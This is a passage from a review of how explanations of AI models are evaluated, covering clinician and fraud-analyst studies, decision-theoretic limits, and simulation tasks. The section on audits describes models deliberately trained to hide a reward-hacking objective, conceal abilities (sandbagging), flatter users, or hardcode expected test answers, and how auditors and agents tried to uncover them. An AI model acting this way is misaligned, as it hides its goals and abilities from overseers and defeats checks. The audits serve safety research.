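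Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, but there is little support for this in their figures. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or hardly any explanation. When they saw the list of five diagnoses, they accepted the top one 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each version.

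### Audits of planted behaviour

Some interpretability tools are meant for researchers who check language models for hidden problems. To test them, one team can train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask other people to find it with these tools. The first team knows what it planted, so it can tell whether the others succeed.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model instead of doing what its designers want. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

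The result shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but the number of successful teams does not measure how much any interpretability tool helped, because teams differ in skill and strategy, and one that succeeded with a tool might have succeeded without it. Human auditors also do not always succeed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities. It classified one correctly, and two after it was allowed to retrain them.

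To measure what each tool adds, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could repeat an audit many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or promoting itself. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each audit. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

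The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue and did not look inside it, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced success to 22.3%, partly because models then falsely reported faults and the agent followed these false leads.

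The choice of baseline matters here too. On one model trained to criticise AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 of 16 with two tools that only prompted the model. The evidence for sparse autoencoders looks strong only when chatting is the baseline. Krishnan's argument is a reason to make this kind of comparison with alternatives.

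The audits also showed that an agent can fail to use a tool's helpful output, a problem that checking the output alone would miss. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a useful clue by producing features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap".

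These audits fall outside Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which requires human participants. They still realistically test tools that AI agents will use, but human researchers might do better or worse with the same tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might have used the clues better.

### Few experts and narrow results

Experiments with experts are often small because few experts are available. The three fraud analysts were the partner company's entire staff of specialists in online retail fraud. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) describe their evaluation of a tool for comparing explanations as closest to the application-grounded kind. That evaluation also had three participants, who found the tool useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions. Their opinions, like the fraud analysts' confidence, do not measure performance.

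Many researchers never test explanations on experts. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 medical imaging studies and found none that checked whether clinicians understood an explanation or changed a decision because of it. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveyed medical models that explain their predictions by comparison with typical examples and found only one experiment with clinicians, the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues.

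Experiments are also short. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that in their normal work they regularly learn which decisions were wrong. With that feedback during the experiment, they might have learned when to rely on an explanation. Some of them also checked the explanations against the data more carefully than they might in live work, which may have exaggerated how much time the explanations added. A longer study could settle this, but it would take more of the analysts' time. People also can't repeat an audit after learning the answer.

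Even a well-run study covers only one setting. Radiologists gained from step-by-step reasoning on published cases, but this does not show that it would help in a busy hospital, let alone that heatmaps would. Each new combination of users, task and explanation needs its own experiment unless a simpler test can predict the outcome.

Tools that help with one model may not help with another. In *AuditBench*, tools for looking inside a model helped the agent investigating it when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing that behaviour and had received the weaker kind of training against confessing. With the stronger kind, the agent was slightly less successful on average using the same tools than when it only chatted with the model.

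In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave an AI agent conversations with a model and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. In one conversation, the model misjudged the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

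Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. All three kinds had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour, but none improved the agent's predictions. The change from planted to natural behaviour may not explain this, because the task had also changed from discovering a behaviour to predicting the effect of an edit.

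## How much an explanation can improve a decision

The experiments with fraud analysts could not show whether the explanations were poor or whether no explanation could help with the task, because nobody had worked out the best a person could do with the information on the screen. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes estimating that limit first and then judging the explanation against it.

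### What information about a case is worth

The method comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. One of Guo and colleagues' examples is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy. A researcher who wants to test an explanation for this doctor has to specify four things:

- The state $s$ is the fact the doctor does not know. It is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not.
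- The action $a$ is what the doctor chooses, a biopsy or no biopsy.
- The utility $u(a,s)$ is a score for each combination of action and state. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. No biopsy scores 0.5 either way, so a biopsy is worth doing only if the chance of disease is above 50%.
- The signals are what the doctor can see before choosing: the patient's features $x$, the model's prediction $\hat{y}$ and the explanation $z$.

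The researcher also needs data on how often each state occurs with each signal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else has to treat everyone alike. Biopsies for all would score 0.3 on average and biopsies for none 0.5, so the best expected score without information about the case is $R_0 = 0.5$. A doctor who sees the features can choose separately for each patient, and the best expected score is then $R_X$:

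$$R_0 = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)], \qquad R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid x]\Big]$$

Suppose the only useful feature is a risk sign that marks 40% of patients. Of the marked patients, 60% have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. The best policy is to do biopsies on the marked patients only:

$$R_X = 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.54$$

Guo and colleagues call the difference, $R_X - R_0 = 0.04$, the theoretical value of explanation. It is the most anyone could gain by using the information about each patient perfectly instead of ignoring it. It depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is close to zero, a researcher should find another task before concluding that the explanation is poor.

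Now suppose an explanation flags a random half of the marked patients and nobody else. A doctor who saw only the flags would biopsy the flagged 20% of patients. Among the other 80%, the disease rate is 22.5%, too low for a biopsy. The expected score is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.52$. The explanation by itself supplies half of the theoretical value, and the doctor would have to get the rest from the patient's features.

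### What people already know

An explanation can improve decisions less when people already use the information well. Guo and colleagues therefore collect people's decisions without the explanation and calculate $R_H$, the best expected score an ideal reasoner could achieve from those decisions alone. The human-complementary value is $R_X - R_H$, the part of the theoretical value that the decisions do not already contain.

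Suppose the doctors already do biopsies on three quarters of the marked patients and on nobody else, and that the explanation's flags are unrelated to which marked patients they miss. An ideal reasoner could then score as follows:

| What the ideal reasoner sees | Patients who get a biopsy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the patient | None | 0.500 |
| The explanation | 20% | 0.520 |
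| The doctors' decisions | 30% | 0.530 |
| The doctors' decisions and the explanation | 35% | 0.535 |
| The risk sign | 40% | 0.540 |

The human-complementary value is only 0.01, although the theoretical value is 0.04. The explanation contains half of that 0.01.

The behavioural value is people's average score when they are shown the explanation minus their average score when they are not, preferably measured in a randomised experiment. If the doctors' average rose from 0.530 to 0.535, the behavioural value would be 0.005. An experiment with different patients in each group would need about 13,500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the full 0.01, so a null result from a few hundred patients would provide almost no evidence about the quality of the explanation. If the human-complementary value were large, the same null result would be a reason to look for a better explanation,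 or to train doctors to use this one.

A low human-complementary value can be misleading, however, because it measures the information in people's decisions, not how good the decisions are. A doctor who misunderstands the risk sign, for example, might do biopsies only on the unmarked patients. This doctor scores just 0.26, but an ideal reasoner could work out from the decisions exactly who has the sign, so the human-complementary value is zero. An explanation that corrected the misunderstanding would add 0.28 to the doctor's score. Researchers should therefore also look at people's actual scores.

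In that example, the behavioural value is seven times the theoretical value. Guo and colleagues accept that this can happen when people do worse than they would by ignoring the case. They see it as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people how common the disease is might have helped just as much.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such a reasoner knows how likely the disease is for every combination of features and prediction. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease after also seeing the explanation is

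$$p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = \frac{p(z \mid x, \hat{y}, s)\; p(s \mid x, \hat{y})}{p(z \mid x, \hat{y})} = p(s \mid x, \hat{y})$$

The two terms for $z$ cancel because, once the features and the prediction are fixed, the explanation is the same whether or not the patient is ill. The result also holds for the random flags, since chance alone decides which marked patients get one. By the same reasoning, if the doctor can see all the model's inputs, the prediction adds no information about whether the patient is ill either.

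This is why $R_X$ is a limit for everyone, with or without an explanation. In practice, a doctor may exceed it by knowing something the model does not, perhaps from talking to the patient. Guo and colleagues check for this by giving the ideal reasoner the doctors' decisions along with the model's inputs. If the reasoner's score rises, the doctors must know something extra, and the higher score becomes the limit.

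Real doctors do not know the probability of disease for every combination of features, so an explanation can still help them. A doctor might overlook a faint shadow on an X-ray until a heatmap highlights it. Another who knows the risks but might choose carelessly under time pressure could use the explanation to judge whether to accept the model's prediction. A doctor who does not know how the features or the predictions relate to the disease is harder to help. The explanation would have to provide that information directly, for example by stating how likely the prediction is to be right. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which applies the same theory to people and AI systems working together, also treats the ideal reasoner as a standard of comparison, not a description of people.

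With real data, the limit can be hard to estimate. Every X-ray is unique, so hospital records contain only one outcome for each, and a reasoner who memorised them would appear to be perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, learning the disease rate in each group from part of the data and checking it on the rest. Using chest X-rays and the same utilities as in the biopsy example, they estimated a theoretical value of about 0.12. SHAP and LIME scores alone provided less of this value than examples of similar patients did, and every explanation provided much less than the full amount. But grouping discards detail, so the true limit may be higher, and a person who sees the original images could exceed the estimate.

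### Fake hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse two well-known experiments. One came from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, in which Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and the researchers who compiled the data had paid people to write the fakes. A linear model classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

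| What participants saw besides the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap of the ten most important words | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Guo and colleagues estimate that adding a heatmap to the prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and that adding similar reviews raised it by 8. The decisions people made without explanations contained only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

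But Lai and Tan also included a placebo, a heatmap that highlighted words at random. It raised accuracy by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). Random highlighting contains no information about the model, so most of the real heatmap's benefit may not have come from which words it highlighted.

A likely reason is that any heatmap made people follow the model more often, and the model was much better than they were. People agreed with the prediction 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. If a person follows the model on a share $t$ of the reviews, without any sense of when it is right, their accuracy will be

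$$0.87t + 0.13(1-t)$$

This gives 71.2% for the real heatmaps and 67.3% for the random ones. The actual figures were 72.5% and about 69%, so following the model more often could account for nearly all of the improvement. The gap between real and random heatmaps shows that people found the real ones more persuasive. Lai and Tan thought it showed that people got useful information from the real heatmaps, but people who saw them were not significantly more likely to follow the model when it was right than when it was wrong.

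Anyone who accepted every prediction would have scored 87%, more than any group achieved. If only accuracy mattered, a website would not need the heatmaps or the people, though Lai and Tan argue that there are ethical and legal reasons to leave such decisions to humans.

### Reviews of beer and books

The other experiment, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), used examples on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that people could not succeed just by following it. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The comparison group saw the model's prediction and its confidence (the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right). About 100 people took part in each condition.

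On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People and the model together reached 89% when people saw only the model's confidence, and 88% when the words supporting its prediction were highlighted. The results were similar for the books and the law questions, where explanations also did not improve accuracy significantly over showing only the confidence. Highlighting the evidence for both possible answers did not help, and neither did explanations written by a person.

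On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining only the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. In the hotel experiment, the model was right far more often than the participants, so the same tendency to follow it would have produced a large net gain.

In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the two sets of reviews, the effects of explanations ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. They also found that most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and they write that their method would have predicted the failure in advance. That claim is less convincing because they already knew the results. Bansal and colleagues had chosen reviews with a clear answer, so people who were right 89% of the time could still have improved by reading more carefully,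 and an explanation might have helped them do that. The random heatmaps are another reason for doubt, since they improved decisions without containing anything useful. A better test would be to publish predictions for several new tasks before running the experiments.

Guo and colleagues also tried their method on an audit of language models, loosely based on the search for a hidden objective described earlier. The task was to decide whether a model had been trained on toxic comments, using descriptions of its most active sparse autoencoder features. Showing five features raised accuracy by 0.04. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human auditors and had also written the descriptions, so the result is evidence about how Qwen uses these features. Human auditors might use them quite differently.

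### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It covers 370 effect sizes, or individual comparisons, from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Of these comparisons, 142 (38%) involved an explanation. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe the paper as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, roughly half of which provided an explanation.

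The analysis measures effects with Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$).

Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Compared with people alone, the gain was 0.62 with an explanation and 0.65 without one. This is weak evidence about any particular explanation, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and models. The average also includes both tasks on which an explanation might have helped and tasks on which none could, and Guo and colleagues want researchers to distinguish the two.

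Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked at whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.31$). With both, the estimate was positive ($g = 0.30$), but it rested on only 24 effect sizes and its interval included zero.

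This fits the fraud analysts' remark that in normal work they find out which decisions were wrong. But Berger and colleagues note that no experiment had varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern. Feedback is also not always enough. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was correct, and adding explanations still didn't help more than showing the model's confidence alone.

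A newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), is more favourable to explanations. It covers a more recent and almost entirely different set of experiments. It again found that people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone, but working with AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This may be because explanations have become more useful, or because they persuaded people to follow models that performed better than they did, as in the hotel experiment.

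### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that the person can use the explanations to verify the AI's answer.

In their main example, a person has to decide whether there is a way through a maze, and an AI answers yes or no. Without an explanation, the person can either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is much faster than searching for one, so even an AI that is often wrong can be useful. Suppose a person can identify 80% of a set of images and an AI only 10%, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. If their errors are unrelated, together they will get $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$ right.

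The check may work in only one direction, since a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution. Many tasks offer no such check. A list of the features that raised a defendant's risk score does not show whether the defendant will reoffend. In a film review, the words highlighted as an explanation may all be positive even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

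Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In the other 24, this happened only three times, and in those three cases people and the AI did as well together without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification.

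Guo and colleagues reject the theory because an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer. The biopsy example supports them. A flag does not verify that a patient is ill, because 40% of flagged patients are not, but the flags alone still raise the expected score from 0.50 to 0.52.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Guo and colleagues count any improvement in people's decisions, so they consider the heatmaps on hotel reviews a success. Fok and Weld consider them a failure because the model alone would have done better. Their theory is more plausible by this demanding standard, since people who cannot tell when a model is wrong will struggle to beat it. They also say that verification is a matter of degree and that an explanation only has to make checking easier. On this view, the explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision, as long as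 the person can check the answer.

### Goals that are hard to score

Guo and colleagues' method requires someone to score the outcomes, and the result can depend heavily on those scores. In the biopsy example, skipping the biopsy scored 0.5. If it scored 0.3, the theoretical value would triple to 0.12. If it scored 0.7, the value would be zero, because even a marked patient's 60% chance of disease would not justify a biopsy. Two doctors who agree on all the medical facts could therefore disagree about whether any explanation is worth testing.

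When the utilities are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value for a range of utilities and reporting the lowest. In this example, the lowest value across all possible scores for no biopsy is zero, which is not much help. A hospital would learn more by first agreeing on a plausible range. If the score for no biopsy is between 0.2 and 0.5, for instance, the risk sign is always worth at least 0.04. Some comparisons do not depend on the utilities. For example, an explanation that flags every marked patient is never worth less to an ideal reasoner than one that flags a random half of them.

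Another objection is that people may want to understand a model even when they have no decision to make. Guo and colleagues can account for some of these cases. A researcher could ask people how likely they think the disease is and score their answers with a rule that rewards honest, accurate probabilities. Debugging can also count as a decision, in which the action is to repair the model and the utility is how well the repaired model performs on new data. In both cases, though, the researcher must be able to say what the right answer is.

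This limitation is serious when the objective is incomplete. If the pneumonia researchers had scored each explanation by how well the repaired model predicted the recorded deaths, discovering the asthma problem would have counted as harmful.

Some explanations also have a purpose other than improving the decisions of the person who uses the model. Researchers could test whether explanations help people overturn wrong refusals, but the Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract was entitled to an explanation regardless of the result.

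## Testing with people on simplified tasks

In what Doshi-Velez and Kim call human-grounded evaluation, people, often laypeople, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. A bank could use such a task to test whether people understand its loan model. This is cheaper than a test with loan officers and gives researchers more control. For example, to find out which explanations people follow best under severe time pressure, researchers can design a task in which only the explanation varies.

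Researchers can't measure real outcomes, such as bad loans, in a simplified task, so they need another measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted one that depends only on the quality of the explanation, whether or not the model's prediction is correct. They suggested three tasks: forced choice, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation.

### Three tasks with the loan rules

The two IBM rules illustrate all three. The first applies only to applicants with at least 23 accounts in good standing and allows them to use at most 63% of their credit. The second applies only to those with fewer accounts and allows up to 78%. Suppose an applicant has 25 accounts in good standing, 70% of their credit in use and an external estimate of 78, which is high enough for either rule.

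In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. They might compare the rules with the five-question tree that makes the same predictions. This is quick, but it measures what people like, and it doesn't penalize them for choosing a false explanation. Many researchers still rely on people's opinions. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) split a language model's reasoning into self-contained steps and reported that users found it more useful and easier to use.

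In forward simulation, a person sees the explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. For example, if an applicant fails a credit model's first rule by using too much credit and its second by having too many accounts, the right answer is "bad risk". That answer is right even if the applicant later repaid, because the person is predicting the model's output.

In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to produce a different one. Cutting credit use to 63% would change the output, and so would having three fewer accounts, because the second rule would then apply. Someone who finds the answer about accounts has learned something about the model that common sense would not suggest. In a common variant that is easier to score, the researchers choose the change and ask what the model would predict.

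### Why the control group matters

Suppose people who see an explanation predict a model's output correctly 80% of the time. This sounds good until a control group without the explanation scores 78%. The useful figure is the simulation gain, which is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

The gain here is only two percentage points. The control group can do well because its members already know something about the subject. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who always gives the true answer will correctly predict 90% of its outputs without understanding the model. To prevent this, researchers can choose test cases so that the model is wrong on half of them. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gives the true answer then scores 50%.

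The same gain can also mean different things. Going from 60% to 70% removes a quarter of the errors, while going from 90% to 100% removes all of them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

This gives 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second. A negative value means that the explanation made predictions worse.

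### Finding the word that does not belong

One of the best-known simplified tasks, word intrusion, is older than Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper. It tests topic models, which find groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. Researchers used to judge for themselves whether the most probable words in each topic made sense. In 2009 Jonathan Chang and colleagues instead took five probable words from a topic, added one that was improbable there but probable in another topic, and asked people to find the intruder.

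In the list "loan, bank, violin, mortgage, debt, credit", the intruder is obviously "violin". If the topic's words are unrelated, people have to guess and will be right about one time in six. The usual statistical test of a topic model is how well it predicts the words of new documents. Chang and colleagues found that models that did better on this test could have topics that made less sense to people. Choosing a model by this test alone could therefore lead to topics that are harder to understand.

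Doshi-Velez and Kim count word intrusion as a form of forward simulation because people have to tell the model's true output from a corrupted version. It is a narrow form, however, because a person who spots the intruding word has shown that the topic is coherent but might have no idea which topics the model would assign to a particular document.

### Alien recipes and medicines

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), including Doshi-Velez and Kim, used simulation to find out what makes a set of rules hard to follow. They wrote rules about the food preferences of aliens and, in a parallel version, about medicines for them. Nobody has prior knowledge of aliens, so participants had to use the rules. Each question was about a different alien, so participants couldn't carry over what they had learned.

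One rule in the paper's example recommends dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. A dictionary on the screen listed which foods belonged to each group. Participants answered three types of question:

- **Simulation:** choose a food that will satisfy this alien.
- **Verification:** decide whether a suggested meal will satisfy it.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether the alien's satisfaction with the meal would change if one fact about the situation changed.

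Lage and colleagues varied three kinds of complexity. The first was size. The rules had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line recommended 2 or 5 groups of food or medicine. The second was the number of cognitive chunks, which are combinations of conditions that a reader can treat as one idea, such as "rainy or cold". The rules contained 1, 3 or 5 chunks, which were either named and defined or written out in full wherever the rules used them. The third was repetition, with each condition appearing 2 to 5 times.

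For each kind of complexity, Lage and colleagues ran one experiment on recipes and another on medicines, with 150 crowd workers in each. They analysed responses from 367 of the 900 recruits, after excluding those who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes on a question. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules fairly well.

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly:

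| Change to the rules | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more group in each recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more cognitive chunk | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the chunks instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

After correction for the number of tests, adding chunks and naming them both had significant effects in both domains. The effects of size were significant in only one, and repetition had no significant effect in either. Going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only about nine.

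Lage and colleagues note that researchers designing rule sets had tried to reduce the overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition. They suggest that length and new concepts deserve more attention. The evidence about new concepts is strong, but the evidence about repetition is weaker than it looks. A repetition added about as much time as a line, but this estimate was much less precise. For medicines, the data are compatible with anything from no added time to about five seconds per repetition.

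The researchers expected named chunks to save time by making the rules shorter, but participants took longer with them. A reader who meets a name has to find its definition and then return to the rule, whereas a chunk written out in full takes only one step. The names were also new to participants, so the result is not a reason to avoid terms that users already know. A loan officer who knows what "revolving credit" means, for example, does not have to look it up.

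None of the three kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. In pilot studies, time limits made people much less accurate. Rules that take a crowd worker 20 seconds longer to use might therefore lead a doctor who is short of time to make mistakes.

People made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions and took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them, probably because they had to work out the original answer first. Participants' difficulty ratings mostly followed their response times, but the participants were crowd workers, who earn more per hour when questions are quick, so they had a reason to dislike slow ones.

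Using aliens kept participants' prior knowledge from affecting the results, but real users rely on such knowledge. The doctors could question the asthma rule because they knew about asthma. Nobody can notice that a rule about aliens is wrong, so this experiment measured only how easily people follow rules.

### Which explanations help people predict a model

When the subject is familiar, people can predict many of a model's outputs without an explanation, so researchers have to measure how much the explanation improves their predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured this improvement for two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

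Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed important features with their weights. Anchor gave a condition under which the prediction would almost always stay the same. A prototype explanation showed a similar typical example, and a decision-boundary explanation showed a series of edits that would reverse the prediction. The fifth combined the other four.

Post-hoc explanations can undermine forward simulation tests. A LIME explanation, for example, includes an estimate of the model's output, so people can read off the answer instead of predicting it. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases they had explained. In their own study, they showed explanations only for other cases. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations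 added and predicted the output for the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation for the original input and answered a question about an edited version. Hase and Bansal balanced the original cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, and chose the edits so that half changed its prediction. They also required an answer to every question, because if participants could skip questions, an explanation that applied to only a few easy cases could have looked better than it was.

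Before seeing explanations, people predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for film reviews and 71% for census data. The table shows the gains in percentage points, first grouped by type of data and then by type of test:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
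| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Combination | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant (p = 0.014 for LIME and p = 0.032 for prototypes). With 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. But the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could also have missed useful gains.

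Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but their design does not fully justify this. The same people made both rounds of predictions, and in the forward test they also studied the examples twice, so some may have improved through practice. A separate group that saw the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much practice helped.

One example from the study shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The model judged the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Anchor's explanation was that the prediction would probably stay positive as long as the word "bittersweet" was present. The edited sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so the explanation no longer applied and couldn't help people predict the model's new output, which was negative. Across all the explanations,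 only 7 of 13 answers about the new output were correct.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction. We see no sign that they predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated the explanations higher. For film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. The combination was among the best-rated explanations but did not clearly improve participants' accuracy. These results are a good reason to use simulation rather than forced choice to test whether people understand a model.

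### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in plain language, and people can test the explanation by changing the question. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model says that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

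Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted the model's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The improvement in accuracy was 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance and is far too small to justify the rise in confidence.

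The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Explanations often left people unsure when the new question changed a condition they had not mentioned. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct first guess. One person read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

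Hong and Roth also gave the test to language models, which seemed to benefit much more than people did. The average gain was about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Part of this gain may come from how the researchers scored the answers. The models could decline to guess, and on one type of question the weaker model got only 40.5% right before it saw explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. An explanation could therefore raise its score just by making it more willing to answer. On the questions people had also answered, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

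### When a model takes the person's place

Replacing people with models makes much larger tests possible. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases. For example, a model had to say whether each of two patients, who differed in at most two details, had heart disease. Five other models then predicted that model's answer for the second patient, with and without seeing its explanation of its answer for the first. This comes to about 1.26 million predictions.

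Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors on average. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the largest gain possible. But for about 6% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation cited a preference for not intervening, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

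An explanation can produce a gain without describing the particular model that gave it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, leaving about nine tenths of it. They conclude from the drop that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. They may be right, but most of the gain seems to come from reasons that would apply to any capable model.

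Karvonen and colleagues looked for self-knowledge in another way and found none. They trained each of two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained it on the same kind of data about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The two results are compatible, since a model's explanations might contain information that the model cannot use to make such predictions.

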